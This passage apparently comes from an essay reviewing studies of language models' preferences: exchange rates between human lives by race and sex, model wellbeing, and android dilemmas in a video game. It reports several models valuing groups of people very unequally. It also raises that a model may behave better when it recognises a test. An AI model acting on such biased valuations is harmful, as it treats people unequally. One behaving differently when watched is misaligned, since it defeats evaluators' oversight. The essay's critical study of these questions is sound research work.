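*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous author Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most valued human groups very unequally. GPT-5 valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of other people's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued them at about an eighth of Black people's. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The comparisons did not include AIs, so they cannot show whether the result about GPT-4o's own wellbeing still holds.

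Arctotherium's results show that extreme exchange rates between lives are not unique to GPT-4o. But the procedure was similar, so doubts about the wording remain, and any flaw in the method would recur from model to model. The large differences between models may be more informative, because it is harder to see why the same questions would make only one model even-handed.

In 2026, Ren and colleagues used the same approach to study the wellbeing of models themselves. As *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) explains, they fitted utilities to models' choices between experiences the models could go through. They could also predict these choices from the models' internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as from utilities fitted directly to the choices (84.6%). They take this as evidence that the preferences are more than a product of the output text. But internal activity can also change with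 the question, so predicting a preference from it does not show that the preference would stay the same if the question were worded differently.

### Answers and conduct

A preference might not guide what a model does, even if it survived every change of wording. Mazeika and colleagues tried to test this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers argue that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true when an AI agent writes a command that a computer carries out, but a chatbot's answer about a painting has no such effect. The researchers also found that preferences stayed stable at different points in long programming tasks, though a preference can stay stable without affecting the work.

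Li and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring how models act by having them play androids in *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices change the story. The models received screenshots and dialogue, kept a memory of events and chose what to do next. Nine of the twelve models made significantly different choices in the game than in bare text versions of the same dilemmas.

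Even in text, the models that almost always let an android die to save a human were much less likely to choose to kill one to obtain information vital to human safety. Seven of the twelve refused in more than half of cases. GPT-4.1 refused 95% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini never refused. Claude Sonnet 3.7 explained in one answer that killing the android would reinforce the idea that androids are mere tools.

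Li and colleagues see this as an inconsistency, because the models abandoned a principle of putting humans first. But many people would let one stranger die to save another and still refuse to kill a stranger for information. The refusals suggest that the models gave the android some moral standing, not that they ranked it above humans. Reading about the game may also have influenced the models. In the scene the dilemma comes from, an android's creator tests its empathy by offering it information if it shoots another android, so the models might have seen refusal as the right answer.

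The scores from the game are also hard to interpret as a measure of concern for humans. Li and colleagues scored harmlessness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for choices that protect people. They counted refusing to shoot the android as harmful, because the information would help to protect people, so a low score can come from reluctance to kill a machine as well as from indifference to a person. The models scored between 0.37 and 0.68, which seems low for systems that nearly always saved the human in text.

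A game is still a poor substitute for a real task. A model playing an android may do what would suit the character, and nobody gets hurt if it chooses badly. It may also behave better if it recognises a test. In ordinary work, moral choices are rarely explicit. An AI agent might have to compare charities, advise on a military conflict or set safety rules for a factory without being asked how much a life is worth. Researchers could simulate such tasks, change only who would be harmed, and measure how much the agent would spend to protect a person or another AI.
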